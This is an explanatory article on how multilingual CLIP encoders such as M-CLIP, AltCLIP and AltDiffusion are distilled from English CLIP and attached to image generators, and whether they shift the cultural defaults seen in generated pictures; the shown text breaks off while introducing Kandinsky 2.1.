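# Multilingual CLIP encoders in text-to-image generation and their effect on cultural defaults

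## What is a cultural default, and what does the text encoder have to do with it?

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most generators first pass the prompt through a text encoder, a network that turns words into lists of numbers, and the rest of the program uses only those numbers to make the image. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator from 2022, originally used the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks (one for text, one for images) that OpenAI released in 2021 and trained mostly on English captions.

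A multilingual CLIP encoder replaces the generator's text encoder. It accepts Hindi, Chinese or Arabic and produces the kind of numbers the generator expects. Researchers began fitting such encoders to image generators in 2022, which lets people write prompts in their own language. Given the word "wedding" and no country, English-trained generators tend to produce something close to an American wedding. It is an open question whether using the Hindi word with a multilingual encoder changes the picture.

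### From prompt to picture

A tokenizer splits the prompt "a photo of a wedding" into tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of about 49,000. Each of these five common English words is one token. The tokenizer then adds a start marker and an end marker and pads the result to 77 positions.

CLIP's text encoder then produces a vector of 768 numbers for each position. Each vector can also reflect the positions before it, but not those after it, so the vector at "wedding" carries information from "a photo of a". Together, the 77 vectors are the prompt's embedding. The embedding is not necessarily neutral even though the prompt names no place, because the vector for "wedding" depends on how CLIP was trained.

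The image generator follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). To save computation, it works on a compressed version of the picture. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, the compressed version is a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each. The grid starts as random noise. At each step, a network called the U-Net estimates the noise in the grid and the program removes some of it. After perhaps 50 steps, a decoder expands the grid into pixels.

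The prompt enters through cross-attention layers inside the U-Net. Each one computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V, with Q = W_Q·φ(z), K = W_K·τ(y), V = W_V·τ(y)

Here φ(z) is the U-Net's internal state for the noisy grid, τ(y) is the embedding of the prompt y, d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the three W matrices hold weights learned in training. Every location in the picture has a query (a row of Q), which the layer compares with the 77 keys (K). The softmax turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and the layer sums the 77 values (V) using these weights. The U-Net gets information from the prompt only through these keys and values. A patch where a dress is forming may put most of its weight on "wedding", and that token's value then pushes the patch towards one sort of dress.

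The U-Net learned to use this information from captioned images. Training added noise to an image, gave the U-Net the noisy grid and the caption's embedding, and penalised the squared error in its estimate of the noise. Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder and the U-Net together, but Stable Diffusion's developers kept CLIP's encoder fixed, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. Training therefore fitted the U-Net, including its key and value matrices, to the output of one particular encoder, and any replacement encoder has to work with the U-Net that resulted.

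### What CLIP learned from English captions

CLIP's training is contrastive. The two networks receive a large batch of N images with their N captions and produce one vector for each. They then score every image against every caption by the angle between the vectors, which gives N² scores, of which only N belong to true pairs. For image i the penalty is

−log [ exp(s_ii/T) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/T) ]

where s_ij is the score of image i with caption j and T is a scaling constant. A matching penalty applies to each caption. Training lowers both, which pulls a caption towards its own image and away from the rest of the batch. Nobody supplies a definition of a wedding. The word gets its place from the photographs that people on the web happened to caption with it.

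English dominated because of how OpenAI collected those captions. The company gathered 400 million pairs by looking for text that contained one of 500,000 search terms. The base list of terms was every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, so a Tamil caption had little chance of being included. OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP tells users to keep to English because the company had not deliberately trained the model for other languages or tested it on them. It adds that the data lean towards more developed nations and younger, male internet users.

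English captions describe some countries far more often than others. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify the countries mentioned in captions for 20 everyday nouns, such as "house" and "flag", from three large English caption datasets. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the samples, African countries for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. A country's share was strongly correlated with its GDP (0.82). One of the datasets was the English part of Re-LAION, a cleaned release of the LAION collection that Stable Diffusion was trained on. The percentages are a proxy because they leave out captions that mention no place, which arguably do most to shape what a model associates with a bare word like "wedding".

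The cultural default also depends on the subject of the picture. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports that captions in LAION-400M, an older English collection, mention China more often than any other country, but only 23% of those images show a person. Among images that show people, as wedding pictures do, the United States comes first.

### Defaults, named subjects and stereotypes

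Image generation starts from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. A cultural default is the distribution of cultures across those pictures when the prompt names no culture. If we generate a thousand pictures of weddings and sort them by the culture each appears to show, the proportions are the default. Calling that default Western means claiming that a large share of the pictures look Western, so a single picture of a church wedding is little evidence for it.

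Every generator has some default, because a picture of a wedding has to show clothes and a room even if the prompt doesn't describe them. Participants in the workshops behind *Back to the Communities* (2025) found that the prompt "standard breakfast" almost always produced North American bacon and eggs. Most considered this a problem. Some accepted that a vague prompt needs a default and objected only to its always being Western.

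Whether a generator can draw a named cultural subject is a separate question. Such a subject is a thing, person, place or custom tied to a culture and named in the prompt, such as a qipao (a Chinese dress) or a painting by Qi Baishi. *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (Bayramli, Suleymanzade et al., 2025) tested this with prompts that named both the artefact and its country. Three people from each of ten countries rated the images from 1 to 5. For the generator FLUX.1-dev, the match between image and description was rated as low as 1.54 for Ethiopian clothing and 1.55 for South Korean food, while the United States and the United Kingdom scored highest. The study classed South Korea as overrepresented, and it found no statistically significant gap between overrepresented and underrepresented countries. That is not surprising with three raters per country, but it means the result shows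 little more than a ranking led by the United States. *Culture in Action* (2025) found a similarly modest gap when it tested social activities in named countries. The Chinese generator Qwen-Image scored 0.60 for faithfulness on the Global North and 0.55 on the Global South.

Neither study measures a default, though both are easily cited as if they did. A generator could draw a flawless qipao on request and still put every bride in a white gown when the prompt doesn't specify her dress. It could also produce a varied mix of weddings for the prompt "wedding" but draw a qipao very badly when asked for one.

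Stereotyped drawing is a separate problem, in which the prompt names a people or a country and the generator reduces it to a few stock symbols. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) documented this in the wording that commercial services silently add to a user's prompt before drawing. The words added for Mexico included "sombrero", "mariachi" and "cactus". Those added for Finland were "snow" and "birch", even when the prompt was about advertising or politics. The distinction matters for judging multilingual encoders, because a changed default can still be a stereotype. If a Hindi prompt put marigolds and an elephant into every wedding, the default would have changed, but the pictures would hardly show India as Indians know it.

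### The defaults of English-centred generators

When CompVis released Stable Diffusion, it acknowledged that "white and western cultures are often set as the default" in the model, but researchers measured this only later.

A study presented in 2024 at CHI, a human-computer interaction conference, compared DALL-E 2 with two versions of Stable Diffusion across 30 countries from ten cultural clusters and nine subjects, including food, clothing and festivals. The researchers generated pictures with the country named, trained classifiers to recognise each country's pictures, and then ran the classifiers on pictures whose prompts said only "from a country". The African cluster's share of these pictures was 47% of its share of world population, and the South-East Asian cluster's was 16.5%. The models did not all favour English-speaking countries. The English-speaking cluster received about 24%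 of DALL-E 2's pictures but only 3 to 4% of those from Stable Diffusion 2.1, which leaned towards Latin and Eastern Europe. The prompt may explain part of this, because it asked for a "special" item from a country and so invited something distinctive. The classifiers also sometimes disagreed, with one assigning 13.6% of DALL-E 2's pictures to the Nordic cluster and the other 25.3%.

*Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* (2023) asked people in 27 countries how well images from prompts that named no country reflected their own surroundings. Only the United States (3.35) and India (3.23) averaged above 3 out of 5. Greece scored lowest at 1.94, just below Japan, and Finland was third lowest, so "Western" is evidently an imprecise label for these generators' defaults.

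Newer models still show this default. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) generated images with five open models, including Qwen-Image, from prompts that named one of six countries or no country. The study sorted the images into visual clusters and compared how each country's images were spread across them. The closest pair was the United States and "no country", with a proximity of 0.892, and their bride-and-groom pictures are almost identical. However, China and Korea were nearly as close to each other (0.888), and the United States was the only Western country of the six, so the result does not show whether the default is American or European.

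Urman and colleagues, whose study covers several European countries, measured how much each service's rewritten prompt changed when the user named a country. It changed least for the United States in all three services tested (DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5), then for the United Kingdom, then for Germany. The American and British prompts were in English, like the prompts without a country, which would make them more similar anyway. But the prompts about India and Australia were also in English, and they changed more than the German-language prompts about Germany. An American default, with Britain next closest and then Germany, fits the recent evidence better than a generically Western one.

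### Why changing the encoder is a useful test

Several components could produce such a default. The text encoder may place "wedding" near American weddings in its embedding space. Even if the embedding is balanced, the U-Net may generate the kind of wedding most common in its training images. In commercial services that rewrite prompts, the rewritten prompt may specify an American wedding before the encoder processes it.

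CLIP is clearly not the only cause of cultural defaults. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) introduced Google's Imagen, which used a large language model instead of CLIP as its text encoder. The paper still reported social and cultural biases in Imagen's pictures of activities, events and objects. Like CLIP, Imagen was trained on images with English captions.

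The best attempt to work out how much each part of Stable Diffusion contributes to bias concerns gender. For 80 occupations, *LightFair* (2025) measured how much closer the text embedding was to pictures of one sex than to pictures of the other. The larger this gap, the more uneven the split between the sexes in the generated images. For six occupations, the paper also measured the gap in the generated images and found it was larger than the gap in the text embeddings. It concluded that the encoder introduces a bias and the U-Net amplifies it. The amplification is less certain than the correlation, because distances between texts and distances between images may not be on the same scale. It is a reasonable guess that cultural bias works the same way.

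Researchers can therefore test the encoder's role by replacing it and leaving the U-Net unchanged. The U-Net can still draw only what it learned to draw, but a different embedding may lead it to draw a different part of that range. If the mix of weddings in the images changes, the old embedding was responsible for at least some of the default. If the mix stays the same, either the new encoder reproduces the old embedding or the U-Net cancels out the difference, and comparing the embeddings directly can show which.

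In practice, the prompt's language usually changes along with the encoder, and some teams also retrain the U-Net. A fair comparison needs a translation baseline, in which the Hindi prompt is translated into English and given to the English-only generator. This takes very little work and, when the prompt names no country, produces the English default. If a multilingual encoder leads to the same pictures as the baseline, it may be convenient, but it hasn't changed the cultural default.

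One of two rival expectations for such a comparison is that the images will reflect the places where the prompt's language is spoken. The caption data give this some support. Basu and colleagues found that Spanish, Hindi, Greek and Japanese captions each leaned heavily towards the countries that speak the language. South American countries made up 26.4% of those mentioned in Spanish captions, against 1.8% in English ones. An encoder trained on captions like these would learn the Hindi word शादी (wedding) mostly from Indian weddings.

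The other expectation, called English anchoring, is that a prompt in another language will still produce the English defaults. Most multilingual CLIP encoders learned by distillation rather than mainly from foreign captions and their images. Their makers trained them to reproduce the embeddings that English CLIP gives to the same sentences in English. If that training succeeds completely, शादी की तस्वीर gets the same embedding as "a photo of a wedding", the U-Net receives identical input, and the thousand weddings come out in the same proportions as before. Any difference would have to come from imperfect copying, and not all such differences are cultural, since even models with English-only encoders produce visibly different pictures when the prompt contains foreign script.

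## How does a multilingual encoder learn from English CLIP?

Training a multilingual CLIP from scratch would take hundreds of millions of captioned images, and for most languages nobody has collected that many. Distillation avoids this need by training one network, the student, to copy CLIP's English text encoder, the teacher. The student learns from pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two languages and needs no images.

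The method comes from work on sentence embeddings, the vectors that search programs use to compare the meanings of sentences. Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *Making Monolingual Sentence Embeddings Multilingual using Knowledge Distillation*, started from a good English model M and a set of English sentences s with their translations t. They trained a multilingual student M̂ to minimise

[M(s) − M̂(s)]² + [M(s) − M̂(t)]²

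averaged over the sentence pairs. The first term penalises the student for departing from the teacher on the English sentence. The second penalises it for giving the translation any vector other than the one the teacher gives the English. The teacher never reads the translation.

The main student was XLM-R, a language model pretrained on text in about 100 languages. Its vocabulary covered them all, but it didn't give sentences with the same meaning similar vectors across languages. Across seven language pairs, its similarity scores had an average rank correlation with human judgements of 17.8 (out of 100) before distillation, and the best version reached 83.7 afterwards. A thousand English-German sentence pairs were enough for most of the improvement in German, while Arabic needed far more.

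Reimers and Gurevych considered it an advantage that the properties of the English vector space carry over to the other languages. This is an advantage for a search engine, but if the English space puts "wedding" near American weddings, that association also carries over.

### M-CLIP: translated captions and no images

In *Cross-lingual and Multilingual CLIP*, Carlsson, Eisen and colleagues (2022) applied the method to CLIP and called the result M-CLIP. CLIP's two encoders are connected only through the training loss, so the team could leave the image encoder out of the training and add it back at the end.

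For each training caption, a translation program turns the English into, say, Hindi. CLIP's frozen text encoder, the teacher, converts the English caption into a single summary vector. The multilingual encoder, the student, processes the Hindi caption, averages its output vectors over all the tokens, and passes the average through a linear layer to match the length of the teacher's vector. The loss is the mean squared difference between the two vectors, and training adjusts only the student and its linear layer.

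The first M-CLIP used multilingual BERT, a predecessor of XLM-R, as its student and covered 68 languages. It was trained on about 3.44 million captions, each in one randomly chosen language. OpenAI processed roughly 3,700 times as many samples when it trained CLIP. Of M-CLIP's captions, 95.9% came from Conceptual Captions, a Google collection of cleaned-up web captions.

The team tested M-CLIP on XTD, a set of 1,000 images with captions in 11 languages, and counted a search as successful if the right image was among the first ten results. With Chinese captions, CLIP succeeded 4.5% of the time and M-CLIP 87.7%. With English captions, they were about equal, at 90.3% and 90.1%. That is an impressive result for so little computation, but XTD's non-English captions are translations of English ones, so a model does well on the test if it encodes a translation the same way as the original, which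 is what M-CLIP was trained to do.

Training on more text also helped. A Swedish-only student trained on 2 million captions ranked the right image first for 62.8% of test captions, close to English CLIP's 64.6%, while one trained on 500,000 captions did so for 55.7%. The Swedish scores are slightly inflated because the same translation program produced both the training and test captions.

Larger versions followed, with XLM-R as the student. According to the M-CLIP project page, the developers divided 7 million captions among 48 languages, about 146,000 for each. They trained only on translations, not the original English captions, so the models acquired any ability in English indirectly. This did not seem to hurt English retrieval on XTD. Paired with the largest image encoder, OpenAI's own text encoder retrieved 91.8% of the images and M-CLIP's retrieved 92.4%.

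### What AltCLIP added

A harder test, classifying photographs from ImageNet, showed that M-CLIP had lost much of CLIP's ability in English. ImageNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, many of them narrow, such as individual dog breeds. To classify a photograph without further training, CLIP compares its vector with the vectors of 1,000 sentences, one per class, and picks the closest. In *AltCLIP*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) ran this test in English and Chinese, using the same size of image encoder throughout. The figures are percentages of photographs classified correctly.

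| Text encoder | English ImageNet | Chinese ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 75.5 | 1.9 |
| M-CLIP | 52.3 | 43.0 |
| AltCLIP after distillation | 74.7 | 58.2 |
| AltCLIP after the contrastive stage | 74.5 | 59.6 |

AltCLIP, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, follows M-CLIP's basic method, with XLM-R as the student. It adds English-English pairs, in which teacher and student receive the same English sentence. This restores the first term of Reimers and Gurevych's loss. It also adds 5 million English-Chinese pairs, which the paper describes as human translations. The rest of the text, the roughly 3 million captions in Conceptual Captions and 28 million from LAION-400M, was machine-translated.

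After distillation, the student trained contrastively, as CLIP had, on 2 million Chinese and English image-text pairs, while the image encoder stayed frozen. A nine-language version used 10 million LAION captions per language for distillation and 100 million image-text pairs for the contrastive stage.

The paper's ablation, in which the team removed one ingredient at a time, doesn't support crediting the English pairs with the recovery in English. With machine-translated pairs alone, English accuracy was 15.5. Adding the English pairs raised it to 51.6, about where M-CLIP already stood without any English captions. It reached 74.7 only with the 5 million "human" translations, which also raised Chinese accuracy from 41.7 to 58.2.

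Better translation could explain a gain in Chinese, but it hardly explains a 23-point gain in English. Chen and colleagues suggest that more varied text taught the student about more entities and concepts, which seems right. A student apparently copies its teacher well on the kinds of text it was trained on and badly on others, and image captions are a narrow kind of text. The published version of the paper, *AltCLIP* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), relabels the more varied text "recall-based", meaning existing parallel text that somebody retrieved.

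In 2022, distilling from English CLIP gave very good results for the resources it required. On Chinese ImageNet, the bilingual AltCLIP beat Chinese CLIP, which scored 53.6 after training on about 200 million Chinese image-text pairs. Distillation accounted for nearly all of AltCLIP's advantage over M-CLIP. The contrastive stage raised AltCLIP's score by 1.4 points in Chinese and lowered it by 0.2 in English.

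None of these scores measures cultural knowledge. The Chinese test uses translated English class names, and Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2023), who extended the test to 100 languages in *Babel-ImageNet*, warn that the classes are skewed towards the English-speaking world. A student that gave every Chinese sentence the same vector as its English translation would get the same score as English CLIP, and it would also associate the Chinese word for "wedding" with the same images.

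### Why a perfect copy keeps the default

The loss function makes it possible to work out what a successful student inherits. Suppose a Hindi text x occurs in the training data alongside several English texts, in proportions p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to one. Let t₁, t₂ and so on be the teacher's vectors for those English texts. The student sees only the Hindi, so it has to give x the same vector s every time. Its average loss on x is

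L(s) = Σ pᵢ ‖s − tᵢ‖²

The derivative is 2 Σ pᵢ (s − tᵢ), and setting it to zero gives

s = Σ pᵢ tᵢ

The loss is lowest when the student's vector for a text equals the average of the teacher's vectors for its English counterparts. If those teacher vectors differ, no student can reduce the loss to zero.

When x has one exact translation, the average is that translation's vector. An unchanged generator given this vector draws the same pictures for both prompts, which is the purest form of English anchoring. The training doesn't teach the student about Indian weddings, and it would increase the student's loss for moving शादी (wedding) closer to them than the teacher places "wedding".

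A toy example with invented numbers shows what happens when the translations vary. Let the vectors have two axes, "event" and "Western dress". The teacher gives "wedding" the vector (1.0, 0.6) and "Indian wedding" the vector (1.0, −0.5). Suppose 90% of the occurrences of a Hindi word come with "wedding" and 10% with "Indian wedding". The ideal student gives the word

0.9 × (1.0, 0.6) + 0.1 × (1.0, −0.5) = (1.0, 0.49)

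The Western-dress value has fallen by less than a fifth. It would reach zero if "Indian wedding" appeared in about 55% of the pairs. A value of 0.49 doesn't translate directly into a share of the pictures, because a U-Net may not respond in proportion to its input.

For captions machine-translated from English, even 10% is probably too high. A competent program translates "Indian wedding" as भारतीय शादी, keeping the adjective, so शादी appears alone almost only where the English caption had "wedding" alone. A Hindi speaker describing the same photograph would probably just write शादी, because an Indian wedding is the ordinary kind. The translated data therefore preserve an English speaker's sense of which weddings need an adjective. Text originally written in Hindi might supply some of the missing pairs of शादी with "Indian wedding", if a translator had added "Indian" for foreign readers.

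Reimers and Gurevych's work on sentence embeddings gives some evidence of how closely real training approaches this ideal. They mixed sentence pairs from many language combinations into one pool and checked whether the model favoured some combinations over others. The distilled student's correlation was 0.11 points lower on the pool than when each combination was scored separately, a difference that was not statistically significant. The drop was 1.29 points for LaBSE, a multilingual model trained to pick out exact translations instead. The test therefore detected little effect of a sentence's language after distillation. It used ordinary sentences and a different teacher, so it supports the argument but doesn't settle it for CLIP.

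### Captions that were written in English first

Translated captions also describe what the English writer noticed in a picture, and other people looking at it don't always mention the same things.

Buettner and Kovashka (2024), in *Quantifying the Gaps Between Translation and Native Perception in Training*, measured the effect for German. They fine-tuned mCLIP (a distilled model separate from M-CLIP) on different sets of captions for the same kind of photographs, then tested it on captions that German speakers wrote while looking at the images. Average recall was 33.4 after training on machine translations, 36.8 after professional translations and 38.4 after captions by German speakers.

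Most of the gap between machine translation and native captions therefore came from poor translation. The paper attributes the remaining 1.6 points to differences in perception, though some of that could be writing style, since the same pool of writers produced the native training captions and the test captions. One would expect a small effect between two cultures this close.

The differences in content are easier to see. The English captions mentioned trousers more than twice as often as the German ones, while the German captions mentioned tables 37% more often. The German captions often used "workers" or "athletes" where the English ones used "people". Buettner and Kovashka also counted words in captions that native speakers of 36 languages wrote for one set of 3,600 images. Hindi and Bengali captions mentioned trees about twice as often as those in European languages.

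*Mapping Written Words to Spoken Words in a Different Language* (2026) reports that English speakers name the sport in a picture, such as baseball or bowling, whereas Hindi speakers tend to call it a game (khel) or describe something else in the scene.

The English slant survives even good translation, because translators work from the sentence rather than the picture. *A Large-Scale Multilingual Study of Visual Constraints on Linguistic Selection of Descriptions* (2023) compared translated German and Chinese captions with the English originals and with captions that native speakers wrote themselves. In nine of ten comparisons, the translations agreed more with the English originals than with the native speakers' captions. *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity Across Languages* (2025) calls this an "English perceptual bias" and examines it in Japanese as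 well as German.

Adding images to the training doesn't remove it either if the captions are still translations. NLLB-CLIP, for example, learned from images with captions machine-translated from English into 201 languages (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025, *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias*).

### Where the argument can fail

The derivation assumes that the student reaches the minimum of its loss, which real students don't do. M-CLIP's errors in English are informative because they can't come from translation at test time. In the 2023 AltCLIP paper, M-CLIP nearly matches CLIP on CIFAR-10, a test with ten broad classes such as "dog" and "ship" (93.8 against 95.6). It does much worse than CLIP on species of flower (26.3 against 79.1) and breeds of pet (49.9 against 93.6). When the task is to identify which of 211 countries a photograph comes from, M-CLIP scores 22.5, compared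 with 31.9 for CLIP and 31.7 for AltCLIP.

The captions may be part of the reason. When Google compiled Conceptual Captions, it replaced many proper names with general words, so a named film star became "actor". A student can hardly learn the teacher's vector for a name that is missing from its training data. The squared loss also favours averages. If the student can't tell two flowers apart, it minimises its expected loss by producing a vector midway between the teacher's vectors for them. Such imperfect copying would make a named cultural subject vaguer, but it wouldn't make a wedding more Indian when the prompt names no culture.

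Another kind of error could come from XLM-R's pretraining. XLM-R was trained on a large amount of Hindi text, where the word for wedding often appears near words for Indian clothes, food and ceremonies. If some of those associations survive distillation, they might affect the picture. The distillation loss penalizes them, but accuracy scores don't show whether any remain.

Culturally specific associations have a better chance of surviving in words that lack an English equivalent. A बारात (baraat), for example, is the procession in which an Indian groom arrives at his wedding. In captions translated from English, the word appears only if the translation program chooses it for a phrase such as "wedding procession", and the student then learns the vector of that English phrase. If the word never appears, its vector depends on XLM-R's pretraining and on how the student generalises from other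 words. Either case is possible, and the derivation does not cover the second.

Whole languages can be missing from the distillation data in the same way. According to Geigle and colleagues, the larger M-CLIP's data had no Korean. The model still found the right image for 85.2% of Korean captions on XTD, according to the project page, against 89.7% for Chinese, which was included. The student evidently extended the English alignment to a language it hadn't been distilled on. But the alignment was weaker in Korean. In the AltCLIP paper's tests, M-CLIP scored 25.2 on the Korean version of ImageNet, against 43.0 on the Chinese version.

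AltCLIP performs worse outside its nine languages. On a set of captioned photographs, its average recall was 65.5 in German and 36.6 in Czech, where M-CLIP scored 83.1 and 81.3. Testing more widely, Geigle and colleagues found that AltCLIP was strong in the languages it had trained on and comparatively poor in most others. They conclude that heavy training on a few languages had overwritten what XLM-R had learned about the rest. An odd picture from a Czech prompt would therefore be weak evidence of Czech culture in the encoder, because the encoder may just have failed to capture the prompt's meaning.

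The same study has some evidence that anchoring can reduce accuracy in a language the model already handles well. The researchers took a CLIP model that had learned from multilingual web captions and trained small added layers to match English vectors, using 100,000 translated captions per language. Accuracy rose from 3.1 to 38.7 in Sinhala but fell from 40.9 to 33.6 in Chinese. They argue that English vectors help a language whose own representations are poor and harm one whose representations are already good. The small, narrow set of captions could also explain the drop in Chinese.

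AltCLIP's contrastive stage is a more direct exception to the derivation, because the student's target there is an image instead of an English sentence. If Chinese captions containing 婚礼 (wedding) come with photographs of Chinese weddings, this stage moves the word's embedding towards those of the photographs. The bilingual model had only 2,000 steps of this training, compared with almost 239,000 of distillation, and at a fiftieth of the learning rate. Chen and colleagues report that translated English and Chinese prompts gave "very similar images" with this model, as anchoring predicts, but they show only an example and no measurements.

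For the nine-language model, they observed that images from translated prompts "reflect cultural differences to some extent". This model had seen far more multilingual image-text pairs, so the contrastive stage is a plausible cause. But the evidence is one prompt, for a line drawing of a girl dressed as an astronaut, and the translations are faulty. The English prompt includes "no background", which became "pas d'antécédents" (no previous history) in French and a phrase meaning "no backstory" in Russian. The published paper describes its own nine-language examples more cautiously, as similar images with "subtle differences". Such differences could come from the culture in the captions, the translations or imperfect copying, and a handful of pictures isn't enough to tell which.

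M-CLIP and AltCLIP match one summary vector per sentence, but Stable Diffusion's cross-attention uses a vector for each of 77 positions. Matching the summary doesn't guarantee that the individual vectors match. M-CLIP averages the vectors across positions, and two positions with vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same average as two positions that both hold (1, 1). M-CLIP's loss is the same in both cases, but a U-Net that attends to each position separately receives different inputs. AltCLIP takes its summary from the student's start marker, so the vectors at all the other positions have no target of their own.

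There is no obvious way to match the positions one by one either, because the two encoders split text into different pieces and Hindi orders words differently from English. So the conclusion that both prompts give identical pictures holds strictly only for a generator that uses the summary vector alone. A distilled student can match CLIP's summary vector perfectly and still produce sequences that Stable Diffusion's U-Net was never trained on. When Chen and colleagues attached AltCLIP to Stable Diffusion, they retrained the key and value matrices of the U-Net's cross-attention layers.

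## How is the new encoder connected to an image generator?

The simplest way to connect a new encoder would be to replace CLIP's text encoder in Stable Diffusion with the multilingual one. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2023) tried a similar swap in *GlueGen*, using the latent diffusion model that Stable Diffusion was developed from. They replaced its text encoder with T5-3B, a language model about six times as large, and prompted it with "an astronaut riding a horse as a pencil drawing". The U-Net could not use the new embeddings. The problem was the connection, since T5 is a stronger model of English than the encoder it replaced.

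### Why a plain swap fails

One obstacle is that the key and value matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.4 accept vectors of 768 numbers, while the large version of XLM-R produces vectors of 1,024. A linear layer fixes this. The example code in FlagAI's *AltDiffusion-m9*, the model card of a multilingual version of Stable Diffusion, uses one to shorten the XLM-R vector at every position to 768 numbers. The tokenizer has the same 77-token limit as CLIP's.

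The position of information in the sequence also matters. Qin and colleagues averaged CLIP's output over 10,000 prompts and found that the vectors at the first eight or nine positions differ clearly, while the later ones are nearly alike. Adding noise to the last vector did not visibly harm the image. The U-Net therefore gets most of its information from the start of the sequence, and an encoder that splits a Hindi prompt into more pieces may spread the same information differently.

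Even when lengths and positions match, the numbers can have different meanings. Suppose a new encoder outputs CLIP's vectors multiplied by a rotation matrix R, so its output is R·τ(y). The rotation loses no information, but the U-Net now computes W_K·R·τ(y) instead of W_K·τ(y), so its keys are wrong, and its values are wrong for the same reason. We could fix this exactly by replacing W_K and W_V with W_K·R⁻¹ and W_V·R⁻¹, or by leaving the U-Net unchanged and adding an adapter, a small network between the encoder and the U-Net, that multiplies the encoder's output by R⁻¹. With either fix, the generator would produce the same pictures as it did with CLIP, so its cultural default would not change. Real encoders differ by more than a rotation, but most of the designs below use a trained version of one of these fixes.

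An adapter can't compensate for an encoder whose languages are not aligned. In *MuLan*, Xing, Zhong and colleagues (2024) attached several multilingual encoders to Stable Diffusion 1.5 through an adapter trained only on English captions. With plain XLM-R, prompts in other languages failed completely, because the adapter had learned to map only the encoder's English embeddings. Prompts in other languages did work with M-CLIP and AltCLIP, in which distillation had already aligned the languages.

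### AltDiffusion step by step

*AltDiffusion* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented design that retrains the U-Net, built for 18 languages at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The team started from Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a text encoder from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, instead of OpenAI's. They therefore had to change the teacher too, and distilled XLM-R from the text encoder of OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 with AltCLIP's squared-error loss. They matched the second-to-last layer, which Stable Diffusion 2 uses, and compared only the two summary vectors. They then froze the new encoder and attached it to the U-Net.

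Two stages of training on captioned images followed, both with the same denoising loss that had trained Stable Diffusion's U-Net:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, c, t)‖²

Here z_t is the compressed training image with noise ε added for step t, c is the caption's embedding, ε_θ is the U-Net's estimate of the noise, and E is the average over images, captions and steps.

In the first stage, Ye and colleagues trained only the K and V matrices of the cross-attention layers. They used LAION-5B, a very large collection of web images with captions. Its English part supplied 2.32 billion pairs, and its multilingual part supplied another 1.8 billion in the model's languages. People wrote most of the multilingual captions for web pages in those languages, whereas M-CLIP learned from captions translated from English. The team shrank the images to 256 by 256 pixels, which saves computation and removes little that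 affects meaning. Training ran for 330,000 steps of 3,072 images each, or about a billion examples, so at least three quarters of the 4.12 billion pairs were never used.

The second stage trained the whole U-Net at 512 by 512 pixels for 270,000 steps of 3,840 images each. It used only images that scored above seven out of ten in a program that predicts how attractive people will find a picture, again with captions in English and the other languages. According to Ye and colleagues, pictures already matched their prompts after the first stage, and the second removed repeated and jarring elements. The filter may also have affected the cultural default, because such a program can favour one culture's wedding photographs over another's.

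A final 150,000 steps left out the caption for 10% of the images, which teaches the U-Net to estimate noise without a prompt as well. At generation, the program combines the two estimates:

ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, t) + α · [ε_θ(z_t, c, t) − ε_θ(z_t, t)]

Stable Diffusion uses the same technique, called classifier-free guidance. Ye and colleagues set α to 9 in their tests, which multiplies the prompt's contribution to the estimate by nine. If the embeddings of "wedding" and शादी differ slightly, guidance magnifies the effect of that difference. The three training runs took about 19 days on 64 high-end graphics processors.

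### Two models called AltDiffusion

An earlier release, AltDiffusion-m9, supports nine languages: English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Russian, Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Italian. The 18-language model adds Thai, Hindi, Ukrainian, Turkish, Vietnamese, Polish, Dutch, Portuguese and German. A result for शादी in m9 would be weak evidence about Hindi, because neither the encoder's distillation nor its contrastive training targeted Hindi.

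The two models were also built differently. For m9, Chen and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used the nine-language AltCLIP encoder, whose teacher was OpenAI's CLIP. They trained the U-Net's K and V matrices and kept the rest frozen throughout. The training images were the same roughly 100 million used in AltCLIP's contrastive stage, with captions from the Chinese collection WuDao and from the English and multilingual parts of LAION. So m9's encoder had already learned from images with native captions before they attached it to the U-Net. Ye and colleagues describe only distillation for the 18-language encoder.

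Ma, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PEA-Diffusion*, ran both AltDiffusion models on 200 general Chinese prompts and scored the results with ImageReward, a program trained to predict which pictures people prefer. The 18-language model averaged 0.33, compared with −0.70 for m9. Audits don't all use the same release, so a finding about "AltDiffusion" should name the version. *When Cultures Meet* (2025), for example, tested the 18-language model in English, German, Hindi, Spanish and Vietnamese, only two of which m9 covers.

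### Kandinsky 2.1 and its image prior

Kandinsky, from Sber AI and other Russian research groups, accepts prompts in Russian and English. *Kandinsky* (Razzhigaev, Shakhmatov and colleagues, 2023) describes a version whose parts are the same sizes as those that ai-forever, the developers' publishing account, lists for Kandinsky 2.1. This version uses M-CLIP as its multilingual encoder. The paper links to the M-CLIP project, and ai-forever lists the encoder as XLM-Roberta-Large-Vit-L-14, M-CLIP's XLM-R student for OpenAI's largest image encoder.

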